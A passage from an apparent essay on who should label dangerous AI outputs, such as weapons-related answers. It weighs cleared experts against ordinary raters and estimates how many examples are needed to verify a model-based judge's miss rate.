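Showing ordinary raters a chemical synthesis that they can't evaluate creates a risk and yields little information. Developers could show the most dangerous material, such as material about biological and chemical weapons, only to a few experts with security clearance who work on isolated machines.

The amount of labelling looks manageable. Pandit and colleagues trained their classifier on only 2,500 labelled answers, and ten experts who each labelled 50 a day would finish that many in a working week. The experts could label answers one at a time, and compare two dangerous answers only when designers need to know which is worse.

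The members of a small group may share the same blind spots, and even experts can miss most of the errors in their own field, as the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages did. Clearance tests whether someone is trustworthy, not whether they judge well. Each expert also sees far more dangerous material than an ordinary rater would, so a single leak would be worse. No published study seems to compare cleared experts with ordinary raters on this kind of task, so the case for using experts rests mostly on common sense.

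Developers who let a model do the judging still need such people to check it. To be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than 1% of dangerous answers, they have to watch it catch about 300 in a row. For a miss rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000. Those answers have to resemble the ones the model will judge later, and someone has to know that each one is dangerous. Both numbers are far smaller than the 84,000 replies in Anthropic's base set of red-team comparisons, but a company can't find out whether its model recognizes dangerous answers unless someone looks at some.
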